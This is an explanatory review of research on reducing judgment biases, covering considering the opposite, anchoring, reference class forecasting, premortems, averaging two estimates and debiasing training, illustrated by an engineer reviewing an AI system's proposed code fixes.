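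The second experiment used an alternative that was even less like an opposite. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students a detailed report on two fictional school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. Explaining an easy Norwood win made students favour Norwood. The effect disappeared if they then explained a *narrow* Norwood win, even though Norwood won in both explanations. The facts they remembered about the teams still favoured Norwood. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise the result is less predictable than it seemed, so they start to imagine other ways the game could go.

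The third experiment showed a limit to this. In the early summer of 1993, 115 baseball fans read scouting reports on the seven teams in one division of the American major leagues, and most then explained how the Montreal Expos might win it. Some also explained how a second team might win. For some of these fans, the second team was the Florida Marlins, then in their first season. New teams usually do terribly, and fans in the control group expected the Marlins to finish last.

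| Wins that the fans explained | Average probability that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised fans' estimates of its probability by 23 points. Explaining another team's win as well removed all or most of that increase if that team had a reasonable chance. But explaining a win by the Marlins, who were unlikely to win, removed only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Fans who explained a Marlins win also stayed nearly as confident in their predictions about the Expos as fans who had explained only an Expos win.

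Hirt and Markman's explanation for this failure resembles the one for the ten-thoughts result. It is hard to tell a believable story in which the Marlins win, and people may take that difficulty as a sign that no other team is likely to win either. But the Marlins' weakness has no bearing on the chances of the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division when the fans made their predictions. Fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win ranked the Phillies second on average, while those who explained only an Expos win, or wins by the Expos and the Marlins, ranked them about third. The Phillies went on to win the division.

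A badly chosen prompt could therefore do more harm than no prompt. If the engineer were asked on her form whether a change to price rounding might delete the customer database, she would dismiss the idea and perhaps feel reassured about the change without having thought about refunds. Letting people choose their own alternative worked well for the fans, but they were volunteers who knew baseball. Munnich and colleagues describe a later basketball experiment by Hirt and others, in which an easily imagined alternative reduced bias among people who enjoy thinking hard. A reviewer who dislikes the exercise, or knows too little to tell a likely fault from an unlikely one, may benefit less from it.

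### Two reasons against an anchor

Most of these participants were students with nothing at stake. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) tested a short version of considering the opposite online with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. They asked participants for two reasons, a number they chose after a pilot with six people, who generally found the first two easy and took longer over a third. They also cite Sanna and colleagues as showing that two reasons are effective against hindsight bias, which overstates what those experiments established.

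Participants imagined making two decisions. In the first, they ran a town's public relations office and had to set the maximum number of working days for answering citizens' emails. They first considered whether it should be higher or lower than either 2 or 90 days, depending on the version. In the second, they rated a subordinate out of 100. She had met most of her goals, got on well with colleagues and shown moderate creativity, and in the scenario they had given her either 51 or 91 the year before. About half of the participants then had to list two reasons why the number they had seen might be too low, if it was the smaller one, or too high, if it was the larger one. They couldn't continue the survey until they had answered.

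| | Low anchor, without → with reasons | High anchor, without → with reasons | Gap, without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer emails (2 or 90) | 3.69 → 5.20 | 23.73 → 19.00 | 20.04 → 13.80 |
| Rating out of 100 (51 or 91) | 69.69 → 71.73 | 88.24 → 81.56 | 18.55 → 9.83 |

All four averages moved away from the anchor by a statistically significant amount. In the email decision, the effect sizes were 0.43 after the low anchor and 0.26 after the high one. In the rating decision, they were 0.23 and 0.76. The effect size was larger for the 2-day anchor than for the 90-day anchor, even though the average changed by only a day and a half compared with almost five days, because answers after the 90-day anchor varied much more.

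Most of the anchoring effect remained. The gap between people who saw the low and high numbers shrank by 31% for the emails and 47% for the rating. Even with two reasons, the gap was about 1.2 standard deviations in both decisions, which is very large. On average, managers who had seen 90 days and thought carefully about why that was too long still set deadlines more than three times as long as those who had seen 2 days and thought about why that was too short.

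Nagtegaal and colleagues also looked at managers and employees separately, and two of the eight comparisons showed no significant effect. One was for managers who saw 90 days, who set an average limit of 18.8 days without reasons and 18.0 with them. The employees' average fell significantly, from 25.8 to 19.5. The other was for employees' responses to the low rating, which averaged 70.7 without reasons and 72.1 with them. The managers' average rose significantly, from 67.6 to 70.8.

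The researchers suggest that managers may already have been more critical of the 90-day figure, or may have known that British freedom of information law gives most public bodies 20 days to respond to requests. This is plausible, since managers without the instruction set about the same limit as employees with it. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and fewer than a third of the participants were managers. Going by the reported averages and test statistics, neither difference between managers' and employees' responses is statistically significant, so the two missing effects could be due to chance.

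It is again hard to say whether anyone's answer improved, because neither decision has a correct answer. The rating is especially hard to judge because last year's score of 91 is the manager's own assessment of the same person, and people who did excellent work last year often do good work this year. Some of the 18.55-point gap may therefore reflect sensible use of evidence. If so, arguing against last year's score made people neglect some of that evidence as well as reducing their bias.

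### A registered test on confirmation bias

*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the study before anyone knew the results. This matters because journals have tended to prefer studies in which something works, so the published record can make a method look better than it is. The study compared a control group with groups that were asked to consider the opposite, taught about bias or given a message about social norms.

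They measured two forms of confirmation bias. One was biased assimilation, which Lord and colleagues had reduced in their death-penalty experiment. The other was selective exposure, which is choosing to read material that agrees with one's views. People in the control group showed both. None of the three treatments had a significant effect on biased assimilation. There was little evidence that considering the opposite reduced selective exposure, and teaching people about bias did no better, but the message about social norms did reduce it.

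This non-significant result makes the older success look less secure, because the test was independent and the journal would have published it whatever the outcome. It doesn't prove that the method is useless against confirmation bias, since a non-significant result is compatible with a small benefit.

The failure on selective exposure is less surprising. Considering the opposite is a way to reconsider an answer or evidence people already have, and they choose what to read before that. The engineer could write down two honest objections to the fix and still open only the test reports she expects to support it. An instruction aimed at selective exposure would have to tell her what to look at, for example, to start with the failed tests.

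Capillera (2025), in *Selective Information Processing*, registered a field experiment on a website against disinformation, developed with the Bavarian interior ministry. The experiment will test whether interactive lessons on bias change what people read and how they process it, and should run until the end of 2027.

### Why the results differ

Anchoring may be easier to reduce. Any reason why 90 days is too long is also a reason to write down a smaller number. It is less clear how a reason to doubt her politics should change a reader's rating of a study's methods. Confirmation bias may also be several different tendencies. Teovanović and Berthet, who collected nine measures of it in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, write that psychologists still don't know whether it is a single tendency or a group of related but independent ones. If it is a group, a question that helps people interview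 a stranger fairly might not help them read the news fairly. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, because Lord and colleagues and the registered report both studied biased assimilation and got different results.

People also care more about some answers than others. Few public employees feel strongly about email deadlines, and Hirt and Markman's participants had formed their views on the Expos only minutes earlier. The one belief that students seem to have held before those experiments, that risk-taking makes a better firefighter, persisted. Considering alternatives may undo a recent influence quite easily but have much less effect on a settled conviction. The death-penalty experiment is again a problem for this explanation, because its participants held strong views and the method still worked.

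If motives are part of the problem, changing them should help, and some evidence supports this. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which participants showed no biased assimilation if they expected to have their judgments compared with those of experts and to justify them to other participants. The success of the social norms message against selective exposure is consistent with this, since that message also concerns other people's opinions. But appeals to be fair achieved little in the experiments by Lord and colleagues, and Nagtegaal and colleagues cite research in which politicians who had to justify their judgments made less informed decisions. They add that writing down reasons may itself make people feel accountable, which may explain some of the benefit in their own study.

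A third possibility is that online instructions are too weak. In many of the older experiments a researcher was in the room, whereas someone alone at a screen can type "too long" twice and move on. But Nagtegaal and colleagues also gave their instruction online, and all four averages shifted. A short written prompt is apparently enough to reduce anchoring, at least when people can't skip it.

Sample size probably explains more. In a small experiment, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so the small experiments that get noticed tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. The car study by Mussweiler and colleagues, where counterarguments removed two thirds of the anchoring, was too small to estimate that figure precisely. Nagtegaal and colleagues had about 300 people in each group, and their figures imply intervals for the reduction of roughly 16% to 46% for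 the emails and 36% to 58% for the rating. These results are compatible with the car study but are a better guide for an overseer, and they suggest a reduction of between a third and a half. Chance may also have inflated the original success against biased assimilation.

Findings that the technique backfires deserve as much suspicion as findings that it works. Sanna and colleagues had about 20 students in each group, as did Hirt and Markman in the baseball experiment. Avoiding requests for ten reasons is reasonable, since a long list takes more time and may do harm, but a doubling of the bias is not a reliable estimate of that harm.

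Finally, participants may guess what the researchers want. Asking for two reasons why 90 days is too long is a fairly clear hint, and a participant who only wanted to please the researchers would have moved in the right direction in all four of Nagtegaal and colleagues' comparisons. The researchers named the direction deliberately because earlier research had found that this works better than asking for reasons in general, a result one would also expect if participants were taking the hint.

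The baseball fans' rankings are harder to explain in this way. If the fans had wanted to please, those who explained a Cardinals or Marlins win should have ranked that team higher. They didn't, at least not by a significant amount, and fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win moved up the Phillies, whose win nobody had asked them to explain. So at least some people do think again. The difference matters to employers, because a hint works only while staff want to take it. If the engineer lists two objections and then rejects the fix because she thinks her manager wants caution, the same form may have no effect once her manager starts to praise quick approvals.

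## The outside view, the premortem and the second estimate

Someone who lists objections to an estimate still has to decide how far to move it. People who take the outside view base the adjustment on records of similar past cases, and people who average two of their own estimates move exactly halfway from the first to the second. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, but the method has no rule for turning those explanations into a number. Researchers have mostly measured whether premortems lower confidence, and much less often whether they improve accuracy.

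### Why people expect to finish early

In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this kind of error the planning fallacy. People confidently expect their own project to go to plan, even though they know most similar projects have run late.

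The promoters of a big building may also understate its cost on purpose to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied ordinary student work, where deliberate understatement is less of a worry. They asked 37 students close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished before the records ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their prediction.

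Another group of students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or mending a bicycle. They were 74% sure of meeting their predictions for academic work but met only 37% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to look efficient probably doesn't explain the error.

Buehler and colleagues then had students think aloud while predicting. About 74% of their thoughts were about the project's future, which they nearly always imagined going smoothly, and 7% were about past projects. When asked, most could remember missing a prediction, but they blamed causes that were more temporary and more specific than the ones they gave for a friend's lateness. Someone who blames unfinished work on a temporary cause, such as a visit from relatives, will expect to get more done once it has passed.

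### From the class average towards one's own estimate

The outside view starts with the past cases. Suppose the engineer has to say how long it will take to replace the company's payment software. She would go through four steps:

1. Choose a reference class, such as the company's earlier replacements of software of about the same size.
2. Find out how long those projects took. The average was 12 months, say, and she should also note how widely they varied.
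3. Make her own estimate from the details of the present plan. She gets 6 months.
4. Find out how well estimates like hers have predicted results. The measure is r, the correlation between earlier estimates and how long the projects took, which is 0 if the estimates were useless and 1 if they tracked the results perfectly. She finds 0.3.

She then moves from the class average towards her own estimate, but only as far as r allows:

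corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

12 + 0.3 × (6 − 12) = 10.2 months

An estimate far below the average may be low because the project is easier or because the estimator has overlooked something. If such estimates have predicted poorly in the past, most of the difference from the average is probably error, and the estimator should discard most of it. *Planning Fallacy*, a forum post, in effect recommends discarding all of it by asking how long similar projects took and ignoring anything special about this one.

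The formula corrects too little when everyone is too optimistic, because it leaves a fraction r of the original bias in place. A high r means that people who gave longer estimates took longer, but they may all have been wrong by the same amount. The thesis students' predictions correlated with their results at 0.77. If they had known the true average of 55.5 days and applied the formula, their average prediction would have been 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or 38.9 days, which is still more than two weeks short.

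A better correction compares the new estimate with the average of past *estimates*:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − average past estimate)

A student who predicted 44 days, ten more than the average student, would then get a corrected figure of about 63. This version assumes that estimates and results vary by about the same amount. It also requires a record of both the predictions and the results.

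### Remembering is not enough

In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether thinking about the past would correct students' predictions of when they would finish a task. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer secretly recorded when each student finished. One group made their predictions straight away. A "recall" group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments. A "connect" group did this too, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

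| | No instruction | Recall | Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling past assignments had almost no effect on its own. The students wrote that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but then predicted that they would finish this assignment much earlier. Students who connected their past experience to the current assignment no longer showed this bias, and were about as likely to predict too late a date as too early a one. Their average error, however, was as large as before.

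They also did not use their own histories as the formula requires. Their predictions did not correlate significantly with their usual finishing times, and only one in eight mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts. Buehler and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that the exercise reminded people that something unforeseen might hold them up, so they added some time. If so, the exercise works more by making people generally cautious than by getting them to calculate a prediction from their past.

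A strict outside view would also have given an inaccurate prediction here. The average deadline was about ten and a half days away, so a student who always finished a day or so before the deadline should have predicted about nine days. The students actually took about seven. The task, an hour at a computer, was perhaps too small to compare with the assignments they remembered. In the fifth study, observers who predicted when *other* students would finish relied more on past behaviour and made the opposite error, expecting them to take longer than they did. The forum post also suggests asking an experienced outsider, but outsiders can be biased too.

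### Budgets for large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, developed a version of the outside view called reference class forecasting. Planners collect finished projects of the same type and work out how far each one exceeded its original budget. They then raise the new budget until the risk of an overrun is acceptable to the funder.

Suppose ten earlier railways went over budget by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 45, 60, 80 and 120%. A funder who will accept a 20% risk of an overrun should add 60% to the new railway's budget, because eight of the ten earlier railways would have stayed within that. If planners expect the new railway to cost £500 million, its budget would be £800 million.

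Because this method compares past budgets with past costs, it corrects for shared optimism, which the simple formula does only in part. It can also correct for deliberate understatement, until promoters start lowering their first figure to make room for the increase. But it raises every estimate by the same percentage, so it relies on the planners to know which railways will cost more than others.

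It is hard to tell how much more accurate the budgets become. A railway with a 60% larger budget is less likely to exceed it even if the larger figure is a worse forecast, so a fall in overruns does not establish that the method works. A fair test would also count money that was set aside but not needed as an error, and allow for the possibility that builders spend whatever they are given.

### An hour of training for forecasters

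The largest experiment to include the outside view was part of the forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored after it misjudged Iraq's weapons. One of the five competing university-based teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to short training or none. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results.

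Each year, the forecasters chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities and could revise them until the question closed. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes (also called reference classes), averaging several estimates, using statistical models and watching for common biases. Later versions added political advice, such as finding out what the main power holders want.

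Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
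| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year. The effect sizes work out at roughly 0.3 to 0.6, but they compare averages over dozens of questions. These averages vary less than single forecasts, which makes an effect look larger. Mellers et al. analysed the first two years and found that the training improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

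This is better evidence than most debiasing studies provide. The forecasters worked for months on real questions whose answers later became known, and the training made them more accurate as well as less biased. But they were an unusual group. About two thirds of those in the last two years had some graduate education, and the analysis counts only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year.

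It is less clear that the outside view was responsible. In the first year, a third group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence analysts already do, and improved by 11%. Trained forecasters also tended to revise their forecasts more often (in the third year, they made 4.3 forecasts per question and the untrained group made 1.9), so some of the benefit may have come from keeping up with the news.

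In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used to explain each forecast. Forecasts explained with a comparison class were the most accurate, but the comparison class may not be the reason. People may use one mainly when a good one is easy to find, and those questions may be easier for other reasons. In the same data, looking back over past mistakes was associated with worse forecasts, which Chang and colleagues attribute to people doing so after a forecast has gone wrong.

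### Who chooses the class

The main weakness of the outside view is that every case belongs to many classes. Chang and colleagues criticise the American assessments of Iraq before the 2003 invasion for never mentioning how often countries acquire weapons of mass destruction. By their rough figures, eight of 194 countries, or about 4%, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 26 countries, or 13%.

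An analyst already convinced that Iraq had such weapons could have objected that Iraq was not a typical country. He could have looked instead at dictatorships that had used chemical weapons before, and would presumably have found a much higher rate. That choice is also reasonable, and arguably better. A biased judge can therefore take the outside view, pick the reference class that supports him, and feel that he has been objective.

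A narrow class may also contain too few cases to give a reliable rate. Suppose that 10 of the AI system's last 500 fixes caused a fault, or 2%. Of the 40 that changed the payment software, 4 did, or 10%. Of the 6 that changed refunds, 2 did, or 33%. The refund cases are the most like the fix the engineer is considering, but with only six of them, one fault fewer would halve the rate. If the company has just installed a new version of the AI, she also has to decide whether to count the old version's record.

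The way people explain their failures makes this worse. Someone who regards each late project as a special case will leave it out of the class, which makes the average too optimistic. They could also set r too high. If the engineer had put it at 0.8 instead of 0.3, her corrected estimate would have been 7.2 months.

One sensible precaution is to have someone with no stake in the answer choose the reference class before anyone makes an estimate. Another is to report the rates for two or three classes, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice. Neither precaution helps much if the organisation has recorded only its successes.

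### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem needs no records. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends it for project teams. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

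In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing algorithms for the planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The example suggests that a premortem lets people criticise a plan without seeming disloyal, a benefit that has little to do with anyone's private reasoning.

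Klein also writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, traces this figure to a 1989 experiment in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

The best-known controlled test is in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), where 178 students assessed a plan for a university lockdown during a flu epidemic, under five conditions. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Because the cons-only group also looked for weaknesses, the difference between it and the premortem group must come from something else, perhaps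 from treating the failure as certain. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

This experiment and a smaller one measured confidence, not accuracy. In the smaller one, *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students consider a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the exercise in a group lowered confidence no more than doing it alone.

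Lower confidence is an improvement only when confidence was too high. If a plan has a 60% chance of success, a team that is 90% sure of it should become less sure, but a team that is 60% sure should not. Nobody knew how likely the lockdown plan was to succeed, so the students' confidence may have become more accurate or less accurate.

Buehler and colleagues also asked the thesis students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. This is close to a premortem without the reasons, so the results are suggestive. The average answer was 48.6 days, which cut the bias from 21.6 days for the best guesses to 6.9, though more than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. But the average size of the error, regardless of direction, was 23.2 days, against 22.6 for the best guesses. Assuming the worst moved everyone's date later, including the dates of students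 whose best guesses had been right.

The most useful test of the premortem measured the quality of the risks people found. According to *The premortem*, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo, a scenario based on a real project. Experts scored the ideas without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible than brainstorming teams. They also identified more of the serious problems that people on the real project had failed to foresee.

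That comes closer to measuring accuracy than a confidence rating does, because the problems had actually happened. But 101 people make up only about twenty teams, and a team that lists more real risks must still judge how likely each one is.

In the three studies and a pilot reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also made them more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who imagined failure were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

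These participants worked alone on small personal tasks, whereas Klein's procedure ends with a manager who has to revise the plan. Even so, someone who writes "bad luck" on a premortem form has become less confident without learning anything useful. A better question for the engineer's form would be what she could have checked before the fix failed.

### Estimating twice and averaging

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, combined considering the opposite with averaging. After making a first estimate, a person assumes it is wrong and thinks of a few reasons why. She then works out whether, given those reasons, the first estimate was too high or too low, and makes a second estimate. The final answer is the average of the two. People decide for themselves which way to argue, whereas in the anchoring experiments researchers chose the direction.

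Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the truth is 100 and the first estimate is 130:

| Second estimate | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 10 |
| 120 | 125 | 25 |
| 150 | 140 | 40 |

Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a person's first estimate is 130. If her second estimate is 90, the errors partly cancel, and the average of 110 is as close as the better estimate. If it is 120, both estimates are too high, and the average is off by 25, midway between the errors of 30 and 20. If it is 150, the average is off by 40, and she would have done better to keep her first answer.

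The second estimate can be quite bad and still help. If it falls on the other side of the truth, averaging the two improves on the first estimate as long as the second is less than three times as far off. In this example, any second estimate between 10 and 130 improves the answer. But when the first estimate is nearly perfect, the range that helps is very narrow, and averaging in a second estimate will usually make the answer worse.

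Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Their first answers were typically off by about 130 years. About half then followed the steps above, while the others simply estimated again. The researchers also calculated the result of averaging the first answer of each student who followed the steps with another student's.

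| Source of the second estimate | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth | Reduction in error from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Same person, assuming the first was wrong | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1% |

A 4.1% reduction takes about five years off an error of 130 years. The second estimates were not reliably better than the first, so the improvement came from combining them. Of the 50 people who used the method, 12 became less accurate.

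Critics later questioned whether the special instruction had helped. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each person's *median* improvement across the 40 questions. People who are asked the same question twice often give the same answer, and averaging two identical answers changes nothing. Someone who repeats her answer on more than half of the questions will therefore have a median improvement of zero, however much she gains on the rest. The critics found no difference between the two groups when they used measures that don't depend on how often people repeat their answers.

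In a reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight publications, the earliest from 1932, that found a benefit from averaging several estimates by the same person. These publications are good support for averaging, but most don't address whether people should first argue against themselves. The original paper also mentions a study of the 2007 Swiss election, but in that study people forecast the parties' results from their own point of view and then from the point of view of someone unlike them. Averaging the two forecasts produced gains similar to those for the historical dates.

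Waiting before making a second estimate may serve the same purpose as arguing against the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) describe experiments by Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people general-knowledge questions twice. Leaving time between the two answers made the errors more independent and increased the benefit of averaging, presumably because people had partly forgotten their first answer and what it was based on. Soll and colleagues report that averaging two of one's own answers usually helps about half as much as asking a second person, which is close to the Basel result. They add that averaging generally works better than choosing between the two answers, because people aren't very good at telling which is better.

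Simply estimating twice does little to reduce bias. Suppose again that a reviewer scores AI answers 10 points too high on average, with a mean squared error of 125. If she scores everything twice and her random errors are independent, averaging the scores halves the variance from 25 to 12.5 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the mean squared error falls only to 112.5. If she read the AI's confident explanation before giving either score, it probably raised both.

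Averaging is more useful when the second score comes after a list of objections. Listing objections cut this reviewer's bias to 4 points but raised her variance to 121, so her mean squared error rose slightly, to 137. Averaging the two scores gives a bias of 7 and, if their errors are independent, a variance of (25 + 121) ÷ 4 = 36.5. The mean squared error is then 49 + 36.5 = 85.5, lower than with either score alone. In cases like this, an overseer will do better by averaging her two answers than by replacing the first with the second.

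The engineer can't average "approve" and "reject", but she can average two estimates of the probability that a fix will cause a fault. If she writes 4% at first and 20% after considering what could go wrong, the average is 12%. Whether that is low enough to approve the fix depends on how much harm a fault would do, and the company should set the threshold for approval before she makes either estimate.

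## What debiasing training teaches and how much it helps

The engineer can argue against an estimate, look up similar fixes or average two answers while making the decision. If she takes a course instead, she learns the lesson weeks before she needs it. Researchers who gave people an hour of practice and feedback have reported improvements of more than 1.5 standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.25 across randomised trials in education. Part of this gap comes from better teaching, and part from how researchers measured the results.

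### Inside a training session

Suppose the company wants to stop its reviewers approving fixes just because the explanation reads well. A lecturer could define confirmation bias and describe some famous blunders in twenty minutes. In a training session, the engineer would first make the mistake herself. She would read the AI's explanations of ten old fixes, decide whether to approve each one, and then learn that she had approved four of the five faulty ones. The instructor would point out that she had looked mainly for evidence that each explanation was right, and give her a rule, such as first running the test most likely to fail. She would then practise on ten more fixes.

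Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two detective games that work this way, with funding from the American intelligence community's research agency. In the first, the player looks for a missing neighbour. In the second, she tries to clear her employer of a crime. She has to make judgments such as which of two species of fish is more common in a lake, given one small catch and one large one. After each of the three levels, experts define the biases and the player sees how biased her own decisions were. The game then teaches remedies, such as considering other explanations, and some rules of logic and statistics, such as that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Finally, she answers practice questions. In the second game, a player who gives biased answers gets more practice questions, up to 16.

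In the critical thinking class that Bishop et al. studied, the teacher starts with cases that students get right. In one, someone who may choose one of three envelopes opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others. Students see at once that this is foolish and commit to the rule of comparing an option with its alternatives. For the rest of the semester they work on harder cases, mixed with problems that call for other rules. When they slip, the teacher asks, "Isn't this like the envelopes?" Students therefore spend most of the course learning to recognise when a rule applies, the step that Aczel and colleagues stress.

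The 397 students in this study had enrolled in either the critical thinking class or other philosophy classes and were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those in the critical thinking class ended up less biased on four of the five rules. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of tails makes heads more likely on the next toss.

### The game and the video

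Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments in Pittsburgh. In the first, 243 people completed training on the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation is the real cause). In the second, 238 people completed training on anchoring, projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). About two thirds played a game for around an hour. The rest watched a half-hour video that defined the same biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies, but gave no feedback or practice.

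All participants took a test before training and another immediately after it. About four fifths also took a third test online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. The effect sizes below compare each group's later results with its own results before training.

| | Game, straight after | Game, weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
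| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **First experiment overall** | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| **Second experiment overall** | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

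These are large effects for a single session, and much of the improvement remained two or three months later, but so did most of the bias. An effect size of 1.74, for example, corresponded to a reduction of only about a third. The first game reduced measured bias by 46% immediately and 35% by the last test, the second by 32% and then 24%, and the videos by between 19% and 26%.

People who watched the videos improved more at naming other people's biases than people who played the games, but the players gave less biased answers themselves. In the first experiment, the viewers' score for recognising and telling apart the three biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the players' rose from 36 to 59.

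The reason the games worked better is less clear. Morewedge and colleagues and Sellier et al. (2019) both suggest personal feedback and practice. But the games also took twice as long as the videos and taught rules that the videos left out, and they had no advantage for anchoring. In the first experiment, half of the players stopped after one level, and their overall bias fell by about as much as that of people who played all three, so if practice matters, most of its benefit may come early.

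The experiments also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. Most of the participants were young volunteers, though Morewedge et al. have since tried a single training session with most of the national risk analysts in one European country.

### Watching someone else play

Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, added the missing comparison in a study of 277 people in Boston, using the second game and the second video. One group took a five-minute break instead of training. Another watched a stranger play the whole game on a screen that mirrored the player's, and could not intervene.

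| | Before-and-after effect size |
|---|---|
| Five-minute break | 0.38 |
| Video | 1.52 |
| Watching a player | 1.86 |
| Playing | 2.00 |

Taking the test twice helped a little, but only with representativeness. On the second test, each trained group beat the untrained one by at least 1.27 standard deviations after adjustment for earlier scores, so familiarity with the test explains little of the effect. However, the video reduced projection no more reliably than a break did.

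The people who watched made no decisions and saw feedback about somebody else, but overall they did not differ significantly from the players. It made no difference whether the player they watched was very biased or improved a lot. Perhaps people learn from seeing a mistake and its correction, whoever makes it. Yoon and colleagues point out a simpler possibility, that the explanations both groups heard may just have been better than the video's. The players did slightly better than the watchers, and clearly better on projection, so making one's own mistakes probably adds some benefit.

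*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports a more direct test of feedback. People often choose badly between relying on memory and setting reminders because they misjudge their memory. Everyone in the study did practice trials, but only one group predicted their accuracy and then saw how accurate they had been. After only five such trials, that group judged their memory with less bias than the other group and used reminders more sensibly. The researchers can't tell whether the feedback or the act of predicting made the difference, and earlier studies of such training had mixed results.

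This suggests that the engineer's company could have a trainer review one person's decisions in front of a group. That would be much cheaper than coaching each reviewer separately, and perhaps nearly as effective.

### Training in five minutes

Some lessons take much less than an hour. In two further experiments, Yoon and colleagues taught people to average their own estimates with another person's. Participants guessed the weights of household objects, such as a teapot, saw someone else's guess and could then revise their own. Halfway through, some read a short explanation of why averaging works, some watched a five-minute recording of a person averaging with a calculator, and some did both.

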